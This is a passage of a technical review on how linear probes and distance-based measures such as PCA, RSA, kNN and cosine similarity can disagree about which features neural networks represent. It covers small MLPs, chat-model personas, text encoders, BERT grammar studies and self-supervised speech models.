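After training on 4,096 strings, the network was essentially perfect on held-out strings for both features. Lampinen and colleagues examined its last hidden layer, which holds 64 numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of those numbers passed through a fixed curve, so the output layer works as a linear probe, and its accuracy shows that both features are linearly decodable.

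To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, they ran a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the hidden state from the label:

R² = 1 − (mean of ‖h − Wf‖²) / (mean of ‖h‖²).

Here h is a hidden state with the overall average subtracted, f is the value of the feature, and Wf is the best linear prediction of h from f. The researchers fitted W on one set of strings and computed R² on another. For a feature with two equally common values, Wf is the average of h over the strings with that value, so R² is the feature's share of the variance and therefore also of the mean squared distance.

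In the network that *Representation biases* describes, the easy feature's share of the variance was over 50% and the hard feature's was about 5%. For a feature with share s, the mean squared distance between states with different values of the feature is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times that between states with the same value. The squared distance between two strings is therefore, on average, at least three times as large when their easy bits differ as when they match. For the hard feature, it is only about 11% larger.

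The principal components show the same imbalance. Plotted along the first two components, the hidden states form two clusters that match the easy feature. The hard feature has no visible effect in that plot but appears along the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three or four easy features alongside the hard one, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. They also deleted all but the leading components and computed the network's outputs from the rest. With two components kept, the easy output was still perfect, but the hard output stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

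A point's nearest neighbours may still share its value of the hard feature even when that feature adds little to the average distance, as with the four clusters at the corners of a square. Lampinen and colleagues did not report kNN scores, but they plotted the states with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. The plot clearly separated the values of the hard feature when there was one easy feature, but with four, the separation was difficult to see without labels. PCA and RSA, which depend on overall distances, may therefore stop detecting a feature before kNN does.

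The imbalance can also affect probes. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that matched each feature equally often, then tested them on data where the two features disagreed. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A probe for a faint feature can therefore detect a prominent one instead if the two are correlated in its training data.

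### Why the easy feature takes more of the variance

The network learns the easy feature almost immediately. A probe on the last hidden layer could decode it with at least 98% accuracy before any training. The easy feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, particularly while the network is learning the hard feature.

To test whether this head start explains the gap, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance, overtaking the hard feature soon after its own training began. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) gives independent evidence that order matters. In a network that learned many tasks, the order in which it learned them correlated (at 0.71 or 0.75, depending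 on the measure) with how widely it spread each task across its hidden units.

A second cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways, none of which uses the whole hidden layer to represent that feature. Hermann and Lampinen compared two networks that compute XOR, the simplest case, with two hidden units each. In the first, the units compute AND (both bits are 1) and OR (at least one bit is 1). In the second, one unit responds to the input 01 and the other to 10, the two inputs for which XOR is 1.

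| Input bits | XOR | AND and OR units | One unit for each positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

XOR can be linearly decoded from both hidden layers, as OR minus AND in the first network and as the sum of the units in the second. Yet XOR explains only a third of the variance in either layer, even though it is each network's only output. Most of the remaining variance separates two inputs that have the same XOR, which are 0, 0 and 1, 1 in the first network and 0, 1 and 1, 0 in the second. If a network only had to copy a bit, that bit could explain all the variance in its hidden layer.

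Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the hidden state's variance the hard feature's inputs explain in any form. They predicted the hidden state from the pattern of the four input bits, which has 16 possible values, instead of from the bits' parity. In the XOR example, the input patterns would explain all of the variance. When the MLP had learned both features together, the easy feature still explained much more variance than the hard feature's inputs. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions together account for most of the gap in these networks.

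This second measure favors the hard feature because it counts everything the layer retains about the four bits, including information that does not affect the output. Even in the untrained network, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did.

A feature's frequency in the data also affects its share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature was present in half of the inputs and the other in a tenth. The rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. They suggest that common features effectively receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. But part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a fraction p of the inputs contributes p(1 − p)|D|² to the variance, where |D| is the distance between its two class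 averages. At the same |D|, a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes only 36% as much as one present in half.

Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, usually changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Deeper MLPs and smaller initial weights widened it, and layer width made little difference. The exception was dropout, which switches off random units during training. With moderate dropout and Adam, a common training algorithm, fully trained networks gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one. Before training had fully converged, when accuracy on the hard feature was 90–95%, the easy feature still had more variance.

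### Transformers and image networks

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers that read a sequence in one component, the encoder, and write out the answers one by one in another, the decoder. They also trained two kinds of convolutional network, the standard design for images. One was a ResNet, which has residual connections that carry a layer's input past it, and the other had none. The feature that explained the most variance depended on the network, the task and the layer:

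| Network and task | Layer | Most variance explained by |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, strings of nested brackets | End of encoder | Maximum nesting depth |
| | End of decoder | Type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, English sentences from a simple grammar | End of encoder | Sentence structure |
| | End of decoder | Which noun fills each role |
| Convolutional network without residual connections, one object | Final pooling layer | Colour |
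| ResNet, one object | Final pooling layer | Shape |

Near the output, transformers mostly followed the pattern of the MLP. On strings of letters, exact matches with a target string explained more variance than parity-like features. In the encoder, the pattern could reverse. Bracket depth, which depends on the whole string, explained more variance there than the type of the first bracket. The decoder comparison is looser than the MLP one because each answer has its own position in the sequence, so the features did not share a single hidden state the way they do in the MLP.

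Lampinen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers across 128 datasets of letter strings and found that features the transformer output earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder. The number of possible answers mattered too. In the English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, which has only two values.

The ResNet most clearly shows that easy features do not always dominate. It learned colour fastest and shape slowest, yet shape came to explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that residual connections favour features spread over a large area, but MLPs with residual connections did not show the same reversal. Reducing the ten classes of each property to two weakened the ResNet's bias towards shape. Adding two irrelevant objects to each picture made colour and texture explain more variance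 than shape.

Networks were also trained to judge whether two objects in a picture had the same colour, texture or shape. In both convolutional architectures, these comparisons explained less of the variance in the representations than the properties of a single object did, although the differences had almost disappeared by the last hidden layer.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds no agreed definition of what makes a feature easy. Researchers have called a feature simple if a small network can compute it, if a short program can, or if a probe can decode it before the network is trained. By several measures, computing the parity of four bits is harder than copying one bit, since it requires a larger network, more training steps and more data. The ranking of shape and colour is less obvious, and in the ResNet even the speed of learning did not predict the share of variance.

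### When networks with the same task look different

A feature that dominates the distances within networks also dominates an RSA comparison between them. *Representation biases* uses RSA to compare networks trained to compute the easy feature, the hard feature or both, with five networks of each kind. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another.

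The XOR example shows how this can happen. In the network with AND and OR units, the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 have the same hidden state, and 0, 0 and 1, 1 are farthest apart, whereas in the other network 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same hidden state, and 0, 1 and 1, 0 are farthest apart. The two networks' tables of squared distances have a correlation of exactly −1, although the networks produce the same output for every input. Large networks probably contain a mixture of such solutions, which would explain why Hermann and Lampinen still found positive correlations between networks trained on XOR.

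A similar effect occurred with images. The RSA correlation between two networks trained to classify texture averaged 0.41, compared with 0.62 between two networks trained to classify shape or between two untrained networks.

In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained each network on two features. Two networks that both computed parities looked less similar to each other than either looked to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave much the same result as Euclidean distance.

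Researchers who compare a model with brain recordings often use the similarity between two people's brains as the best score a model could be expected to reach. *Representation biases* argues that if each brain represented the hard features differently, a model that computed only the easy ones could reach that score. The paper also considers whether "bias" is the right word for differences that follow from how a network computes its features. It argues that, whatever they are called, these differences bias the conclusions of researchers who use PCA or RSA.

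### How far the task determines the distances

Theoretical work since 2025 has examined how freely a network can arrange its hidden states while computing the same outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, determined this for linear networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden state is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. As with a transformer's queries and keys, W₁ can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the output if W₂ is multiplied by the inverse, so the distances between hidden states can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task.

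The freedom largely disappears if the network's weights or hidden states must also be small. All solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same similarities between hidden states, and these depend only on the training data. The same is true of solutions with the smallest hidden states and output weights. In a task about a hierarchy of items, these solutions had similar hidden states for items that were close in the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues also found that networks needed such task-specific arrangements to tolerate random changes to their weights, but not to tolerate noise in the input.

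Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with a non-linear hidden layer. Training networks with two hidden units on XOR gave six distinct solutions in two families, and the similarity tables of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. Even when a network's function is fixed, its representational geometry can change, because one can add units that the output ignores, duplicate units or rescale them. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the unit's contribution to squared distances.

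This freedom grows with the number of hidden units. If the network is wide enough and the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, its similarity table can usually be made to correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any other table. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights removes most of this freedom. Under certain conditions, units that the output ignores disappear, and each remaining unit affects the similarities in proportion to its contribution to the output.

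That result concerns individual units, not labelled features, so it does not imply that two equally important outputs should explain equal shares of the variance. In the XOR example, every unit contributes to the output, but XOR still explains only a third of the variance. Small weights can therefore remove idle units without making a hard feature explain much of the variance.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a much more restricted change can alter distances. Its simplest example uses four ReLU units, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart, to represent a direction on a circle. If all four are rotated by the same angle, a linear readout can still decode the represented direction perfectly, but the cosine similarity between the hidden states for north and east varies between 0 and 0.5, depending on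 that angle.

### From small networks to large ones

The parity experiment shows that a network can compute a feature almost perfectly and still give it little influence over distances between representations. It cannot show how often this happens in large models, whose features are correlated, far more numerous and mostly unlabelled. Lampinen and colleagues note that they used small networks, synthetic data and only classification tasks. They cite a 2024 study in which Thomas Fel and colleagues found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also learned simpler features earlier and relied on them more.

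Variance is extremely concentrated in large language models. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream after the third block. Keeping only the eight directions with the most variance preserved about 95% of it, but the model's perplexity rose to 3,441, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,441 tokens. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that six language models from three families needed 70–90% of the residual stream's dimensions to predict the next token, and that where the variance lay did not predict which dimensions were needed.

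These measurements support the idea that a direction with little variance can matter to the output, but the cause may differ from the one in the small networks. In the MLP, the leading components carry the easy feature, which the network has to output, whereas in the six language models, the directions with the most variance had little effect on predictions. Neither paper measured how much of the variance labelled features account for, so they do not show whether ease of learning determines prominence in language models as it does in the MLP.

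## Personas in dialogue models, measured by probes and by cosine neighbours

When a chat model plays a character, its hidden states have to reflect that character along with the topic, the latest question and the rest of the conversation. Sun and colleagues found that a probe identified the character much better than cosine neighbours did.

### Thirty characters and four measurements

The researchers wrote 30 characters, each with a short backstory and a system prompt (the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message). The characters differ in emotion, field, formality and level of expertise. Each character had four separate 15-turn conversations on each of five topics, including hobbies and financial advice. This produced 600 conversations, or 9,000 turns, for each of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B).

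At each turn, they recorded the hidden state of the last token before the model's reply. That state can depend on the whole preceding conversation, including the system prompt. The main results come from the deepest of the six recorded layers, which was layer 28 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and layer 31 of 36 in Qwen.

They then measured how well four methods identified the character.

1. The linear probe, trained with a penalty on squared weights, gives each state a score for every character.
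2. Cosine kNN takes a vote among the ten nearest training states, with closer states counting more.
3. The supervised projection starts from the trained probe, which has one vector of weights for each character. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the ten directions that best summarise these 30 vectors. The researchers kept only each state's position along those directions and ran cosine kNN again.
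4. The PCA projection works the same way but keeps the ten leading principal components instead.

Both sets of directions come from the training data alone. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the characters.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine kNN, all coordinates | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine kNN, supervised projection | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
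| Cosine kNN, PCA projection | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The supervised projection closed 69% of the gap between cosine kNN and the probe in Llama and 59% in the other two models. This improvement depends on using labels to choose the directions. Irrelevant variation adds up over many dimensions, so reducing 4,096 coordinates to ten might have helped kNN whichever directions were kept. But PCA, which does not use labels, lowered the score in all three models, and no number of components from 1 to 50 raised it above the score for the full space.

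### What the controls rule out

Cosines between hidden states tend to fall in a narrow range. Subtracting the average state should widen that range, but it changed the kNN scores by less than 0.005. Euclidean distance gave scores within 0.02 of those for cosine.

Removing up to 25 leading principal components left the kNN scores about the same or slightly lower. If a few dominant directions like those in GPT-2 had been masking the differences between characters, removing them should have raised the scores. The variation that outweighs these differences must therefore be spread over many more directions.

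The gap appeared at all six layers. In Llama and Mistral, the benefit of the supervised projection grew with depth, so the main results show it at its largest. In Llama, the benefit stayed between 0.130 and 0.140 when the probe's penalty was varied by a factor of 100. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 0.500 in every model.

### Testing the comparison

The gap between the probe and cosine kNN is partly due to how the two methods produce scores. The probe gives every state a precise score for every character. With ten votes and 30 characters, most states receive no votes for a given character, and AUROC counts each tie as half. If a state's neighbours shared its character twice as often as chance, ten independent votes would give an AUROC of about 0.62, and a hundred would give about 0.87. Sun and colleagues tried only 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. Ordinary and projected kNN use the same number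 of votes, so projected kNN's improvement of 0.105 to 0.138 over ordinary kNN is better evidence of a mismatch than the probe's lead of 0.18 to 0.23.

The researchers also rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before training the probe and computing both projections, but they do not describe any rescaling for ordinary cosine kNN. Rescaling can change which states are neighbours, so it might account for part of the improvement. However, kNN on ten PCA components of the rescaled states did worse than ordinary kNN, which suggests that rescaling does not account for much. The study does not test this directly by running cosine kNN on all the rescaled coordinates.

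The split puts two of the four conversations for each combination of character and topic in one half of the data and the other two in the other half. A probe may therefore be relying on the text of a system prompt in its training data, rather than on anything more general about the character. Holding out a whole topic would test whether the probe works on topics it wasn't trained on, and rewording the prompts would test whether it depends on their exact text.

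This overlap cannot explain the poor kNN scores, because it should help kNN too. With all turns pooled, the training half contains 30 states that share both the character and the topic of any held-out state, more than enough to supply its ten nearest neighbours. In Qwen and Mistral, most of the neighbours must come from outside these 30. States from the same topic or the same turn are the likely candidates, but Sun and colleagues did not report which.

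### The criteria that failed

The researchers registered several criteria before the analysis. The main one required the supervised projection to beat both ordinary kNN and the PCA projection by at least 0.05 on the characters, but not on single sentences. The pooled results met this criterion.

Another criterion allowed the benefit of the supervised projection to change by at most 0.05 between the first turn and the last. Llama narrowly failed with a change of 0.053, while Mistral (0.017) and Qwen (0.008) passed. A bigger problem is that the benefit in Qwen and Mistral was close to zero at both the first turn and the last, although the pooled data gave 0.105 for Qwen and 0.135 for Mistral. At the first turn, it was −0.005 in Qwen and −0.003 in Mistral, compared with +0.089 in Llama.

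This may be because a single turn provides only about ten training states per character, too few to estimate the projection well. Pooling may also create part of the gap, because it adds differences between turns that affect distances but that a probe can learn to ignore. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is present throughout the conversation, but at the first and last turns only the Llama results support this.

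They also fitted ten directions to the combined states from all turns and tracked the kNN score along them. The score was supposed to change by no more than 0.03. It fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, and stayed at 0.643 in Qwen.

All three models met the requirement that the share of the states' squared length along those ten directions change by less than 5 percentage points. Llama's share fell by 0.7 points, a reported relative decline of about 18%, so it began at about 4% and could have dropped to zero without breaking the rule. That starting share is more useful than the test result because it shows how little the directions that best identify the characters contribute to the hidden states.

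The plan included another test to run if the turn criterion failed, using states recorded at the end of the system prompt, before any user message. Llama failed the criterion, but the researchers did not run the test, stating that its condition had not been met. The test could have helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of the dialogue.

### Why single sentences gave a different result

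Sun and colleagues compared the results for the characters' emotions, which fall into five classes, with results for 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-5, a dataset with five grades of sentiment. Each review sentence was a single user message with no system prompt or earlier turns. The table shows the supervised projection's gain over ordinary cosine kNN.

| Labels | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
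| Characters' emotions, about 9,000 states | +0.096 | +0.130 | +0.154 |
| Characters' emotions, about 1,000 states | +0.081 | +0.046 | +0.077 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | −0.024 | +0.013 | −0.063 |

The number of classes therefore does not explain the contrast, and the number of states explains only part of it. There was also less to gain on SST-5, where the probe led cosine kNN by only 0.029 to 0.091. Sun and colleagues argue that less room for improvement would shrink the benefit, not make it negative. But a projection also loses information. This one was learned from 800 sentences at a time and kept only four or five directions (the paper gives both numbers). When there is little to gain, that loss can outweigh the improvement.

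A probe for the characters' emotions can also use a shortcut that SST-5 does not allow. Each character has one fixed emotion and appears in both the training and test sets, so the probe can learn which emotion goes with each character, much as probes memorised the random word tags in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Holding out whole characters would prevent this, and assigning emotions to characters at random would measure how much the shortcut contributes.

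Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the factors their dialogues combine, which include a system prompt, a long history and several attributes at once. They propose no general principle or cause, and do not claim that the mismatch affects the models' output. They recommend reporting all four scores.

### Sentiment in text encoders

A gap can also appear outside dialogue. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven text encoders, which are networks trained to give related sentences similar vectors. Some of the test sentences came from SST-2, which has the same source as SST-5 but only positive and negative labels.

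Moghadasi reports two distance scores alongside probe accuracy. The margin is the average cosine similarity of sentence pairs with the same label minus that of pairs with different labels. For vectors of length 1 and two equally common labels, the margin equals half the squared distance between the class averages. Mean average precision (MAP) is computed by taking each sentence in turn and ranking all the others by their similarity to it. MAP is high when sentences with the same label rank first, and about 50% when the order is random.

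| Encoder | Probe accuracy | MAP | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 77.4% | 54.8% | 0.015 |
| Arctic-large | 82.2% | 54.4% | 0.005 |
| BGE-large | 86.8% | 73.0% | 0.060 |
| E5-large | 89.7% | 72.2% | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 64.3% | 0.029 |
| Jina-v5-small, retrieval setting | 86.2% | 63.2% | 0.039 |
| Jina-v5-small, classification setting | 83.9% | 73.8% | 0.043 |

Qwen3-4B has the best probe accuracy of the encoders, but BGE-large ranks sentences by sentiment much better. The two Jina rows use the same weights with different task settings. Changing the setting lowered probe accuracy by 2.3 points and raised MAP by 10.6, so one score can fall while the other rises in the same network.

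The proposed explanation is that sentiment accounts for too little of the variance. In the four encoders for which Moghadasi gives a figure, the direction between the positive and negative averages accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the total variance. Some of the variance along that direction is among sentences with the same label, so sentiment's own share is smaller.

Some of the other conclusions are weaker. Across the eleven encoders on SST-2, MAP correlates more strongly with probe accuracy (0.77) than with the margin (0.71), although Moghadasi writes that it follows the margin rather than probe accuracy. The margin also depends on how widely an encoder spreads its vectors, so a small margin does not necessarily mean poor neighbours. E5-large has a smaller margin but a much higher MAP than Jina-v5-small in its retrieval setting. Even news topics, which these encoders are designed to capture,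 had margins of only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three encoders tested.

Margins were also measured for eight other attributes with the same three encoders. For offensive language and hate speech in tweets, all the margins were close to zero, and a probe on one of the encoders did no better than always guessing the most common label. Neither test detected these attributes, although comparing accuracy with this baseline can miss a weak signal that AUROC would detect.

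These results show that single-sentence sentiment can be easy to decode and still have only a weak effect on distances. They do not directly contradict the SST-5 result. MAP depends on how highly every sentence with the same label ranks, while kNN depends only on the closest few, so the same vectors could do badly on MAP and well on kNN. The networks also differ, since text encoders learn to produce vectors for comparison and chat models learn to produce replies.

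### Hallucinations and changed meanings

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a similar contrast between directions chosen with labels and directions chosen by variance. They trained probes on three models about the same size as those in the persona study to tell factual answers from hallucinated (fabricated) ones. The answers came from existing datasets rather than from the models. Probes that used all coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.952. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, a probe restricted to the five directions with the most variance scored 0.795, while one restricted to five directions chosen with labels scored 0.926. A probe needed around 100 of the highest-variance directions to match the latter score.

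The direction between the average factual and average hallucinated states accounted for less than 3% of the variance. The reported separation along this direction was about 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations, so the label accounts for at most about 1.3% of the total variance. Mean squared distances would then be less than 3% larger between answers with different labels than between answers with the same label. The study reports no kNN score to confirm that an answer's nearest neighbours are no more likely than chance to share its label.

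Removing the mean-difference direction reduced the probe to chance, which the researchers take as evidence that the signal is mostly a shift in the average. But the same would happen with any linearly decodable feature, because removing the mean difference makes the class averages coincide, and a linear probe can then no longer separate the classes.

*Perceptual Reality Transformer* (Lin, 2025) uses a distance test that resembles an ABX test. Each of 672 trials compares a sentence about a visual experience with a faithful paraphrase and with one that changes its meaning, for example from seeing a pattern to imagining one. An encoder passes a trial if the original sentence has a higher cosine similarity to the paraphrase than to the altered sentence. When the altered sentence kept most of the original wording, the encoder MiniLM scored 0% on changes of duration, motion, location and control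 over the experience. Linear probes on MiniLM's vectors identified the correct meaning 83.9% of the time on average, even though they were trained on one wording and tested on another.

Lin gives a simple case in which this must happen. Suppose the content of a sentence is a vector of length 1, and one extra coordinate is +ε or −ε depending on whether the speaker saw or imagined the pattern. The paraphrase keeps the sign but changes the content vector slightly, so that its cosine with the original content vector is ρ. The altered sentence keeps the content vector and reverses the sign. Cosine similarity then favours the altered sentence whenever

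2ε² < 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 0.9, this happens for any ε below about 0.22, even though a probe can read the sign perfectly. The results of such tests depend heavily on wording, and cosine looks especially bad when the altered sentences repeat the original almost word for word. Lin also found agreement between the two tests in MPNet, another encoder. It handled negation and motion well by cosine with both kinds of altered sentence, and its probes averaged 93.5% over all seven kinds of change.

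### Grammar in BERT and other models

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, interpret their probe and distance results as agreeing. They took 800 sentences from fiction, divided equally among four grammatical constructions, such as those in "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". They represented each sentence by the hidden state of the special token that stands for the whole sentence. Linear probes identified the construction with more than 90% accuracy from layer 2 onwards. Two-dimensional plots that preserve distances as far as possible showed separate clusters from layer 3.

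The agreement is looser than the plots suggest. Liu and Wu also calculated the generalized discrimination value, which compares distances within and between classes on a scale where 0 means no separation and −1 means perfect separation. The best value was only about −0.072, at layer 4, and separation weakened slightly in later layers while probe accuracy stayed high. It is also odd that probes at layer 1 were near chance even on the verb's hidden state, since the verb alone should give some clue to the construction. For example, "gave" is much more likely in sentences like "She gave him a book" than in sentences like "He fought his way to the top".

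Probes and cosine similarity can also agree only partly. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes based on the mean difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences tended to be more accurate when the datasets involved had hidden states with higher average cosine similarity. The probes still picked up a signal common to different grammatical phenomena after the researchers statistically removed the contribution of similarity, so similarity alone did not explain the probes' accuracy.

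## Comparing speech: phones, speakers and tone of voice

A recording of someone saying "okay" carries the word, the speaker's voice and the prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of the delivery). Researchers can vary each of these while holding the others fixed, for example by having one speaker say "okay" as a question and as an answer, then having another speaker repeat both. This makes speech useful for comparing probes with distance-based evaluation. A probe for one of these properties can ignore the other two, whereas the distance between the representations of two recordings depends on all three.

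Self-supervised speech models such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting the content of masked stretches from the surrounding sound. They compute a hidden state for every 20 milliseconds of audio.

A single vector can hold several kinds of information about a recording. Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, had 19 synthetic voices read 16 sentences, each as a question and as a statement. They averaged the hidden states of WavLM, a model related to HuBERT, over each recording. Linear classifiers identified the sentence 100% of the time and the voice 72% of the time, compared with about 6% and 5% by chance. On acted emotional speech, classifiers trained on WavLM vectors were also among the best at recognising emotion. But a probe can learn to ignore the words only if they are an unreliable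 guide to emotion in its training data. The classifiers did very poorly when the training data never paired a test sentence with its true emotion, which suggests they had partly learned which emotions went with which words.

### Phones and speakers lie in different directions

Phones are the individual sounds of speech, such as the vowel in "bag". *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) compared phones and speakers in three networks that learn by predicting upcoming audio. Two were versions of CPC, which picks the true continuation from several candidates, and the third was APC, which predicts the continuation directly. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each of 40 speakers and ran PCA on the averages to find "speaker directions". They found "phone directions" the same way, using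 the averages for 39 phones.

In the larger CPC model, the cosine between each of the top 20 speaker directions and the phone direction closest to it averaged only 0.13, ignoring sign. Random directions in a 512-dimensional space would give about 0.1, so the speaker and phone directions are nearly as unrelated as random ones.

The speaker was easier to decode than the phone but accounted for fewer of the main directions of variation. A linear probe on a single frame of the larger CPC model had an error rate of 0.45% for the speaker and 25% for the phone, although there were about as many speakers as phones. Liu and colleagues also ran PCA on the average representation for each combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 leading directions, ten matched only phone directions and one matched only a speaker direction. The other two separated male from female voices and also carried some phonetic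 information.

They then deleted the speaker directions. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing each hidden state z with z − (zᵀv)v, which removes all variation along v. The ABX test used sequences of three phones, such as "aba" and "apa". The table gives error rates before and after the deletion.

| Model | Speaker probe | Phone probe | ABX, same speaker | ABX, different speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
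| CPC, larger | 0.45% → 82.3% | 25.2% → 25.4% | 3.38% → 3.24% | 4.11% → 3.77% |
| CPC, smaller | 10.2% → 84.7% | 36.5% → 37.2% | 6.22% → 5.22% | 8.10% → 6.73% |
| APC | 15.5% → 85.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% | 6.77% → 6.45% | 9.83% → 9.24% |

Removing the speaker directions did not improve the phone probe, which could already give them no weight. It lowered the ABX test's error rate with different speakers by 6% to 17% of its original value, because the test relies on distances that include those directions.

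That improvement is modest partly because A and B share a speaker, so the change of voice in X adds roughly the same amount to both distances. Recordings of a single voice also vary along the speaker directions, and this variation can interfere even when all three recordings share a speaker. Subtracting each speaker's average state removes the average difference between voices but keeps the variation within them. In the larger CPC model, subtracting the averages left the same-speaker error almost unchanged (from 3.38% to 3.39%), while deleting the speaker directions lowered it to 3.24%. In APC, however, subtracting the averages gave a lower error with different speakers (9.09%) than deleting the directions did.

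The deletion did not remove all information about the speaker. With an error rate of 82% to 85%, the probe still identified the speaker correctly in 15% to 18% of frames, whereas guessing among 40 speakers would give 2.5%. Liu and colleagues also took speaker directions from 251 other people. Deleting 30 to 57 of these raised the speaker error to only 65% to 69%, but the ABX errors with different speakers fell almost as much as before.

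### How general the separation is

In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to six models, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They deleted the speaker directions one at a time and measured how much variance among the phone averages remained after each deletion. They summarised these measurements in a single score, which equals 1 if the speaker and phone directions are perpendicular.

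All six trained models scored highly. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, so the architecture may account for some of the separation. Within each of the five transformer models, phone probes tended to perform better on layers with better separation, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78.

Phone accuracy was even more closely related to the isotropy of the phone averages, meaning how evenly they spread across directions. The rank correlation was 0.94 across all models and layers, including the untrained ones, and between 0.69 and 0.90 within each trained model. The corresponding measure for speakers correlated significantly with speaker accuracy in only two of the six models. The isotropy of individual frames had a significant positive correlation with phone accuracy in only two models. An even spread of the phone averages therefore matters more for decoding phones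 than an even spread of individual frames.

The separation also appears in other languages. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. Speaker and phone directions were largely perpendicular regardless of the training or test language. Lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin, were less separate from speaker information, possibly because pitch helps to convey both tone and speaker identity.

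Gubian and colleagues suspect that models use separate directions for things that vary independently in speech. Their results for tones and phones fit this idea. Of the three languages, the models separated the two best in Mandarin, where they were most independent in the recordings, and worst in Thai, where they were least independent. However, three languages are too few to establish the pattern. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes a similar principle for phones and their neighbours.

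Even when directions are perpendicular, a few of them may not contain all the information about a feature. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested whether they do on layer 11 of HuBERT, using five methods of finding the relevant directions. They trained one probe on those directions alone and another on the rest of the representation. If the directions contain all the information, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail.

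For phones, the best methods came close to this result. Even random directions preserved a fair amount of phone information but little about the speaker, which suggests that phones influence more of the space. Directions taken from a phone probe's weights worked very well, but so did the directions left after the researchers removed those. A successful probe's weights therefore show one place where the information is available, and there may be others.

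For speakers, all five methods failed when the researchers found the directions using 40 people and tested them on 40 others. Using 1,172 people helped only a little with the number of directions kept at 40. Using as many as 700 directions, out of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, captured more speaker information but also more phone information. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues could not fully remove the voices of new speakers.

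### Whether one space can cluster by both

Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Phone and Speaker Spatial Organization in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, argue that the same hidden states cannot cluster well by both phone and speaker. If all recordings of one speaker form a tight group, that group contains many different phones, and the examples of any one vowel are spread across many speakers' groups. Trained classifiers can still recover both phone and speaker from the same hidden states.

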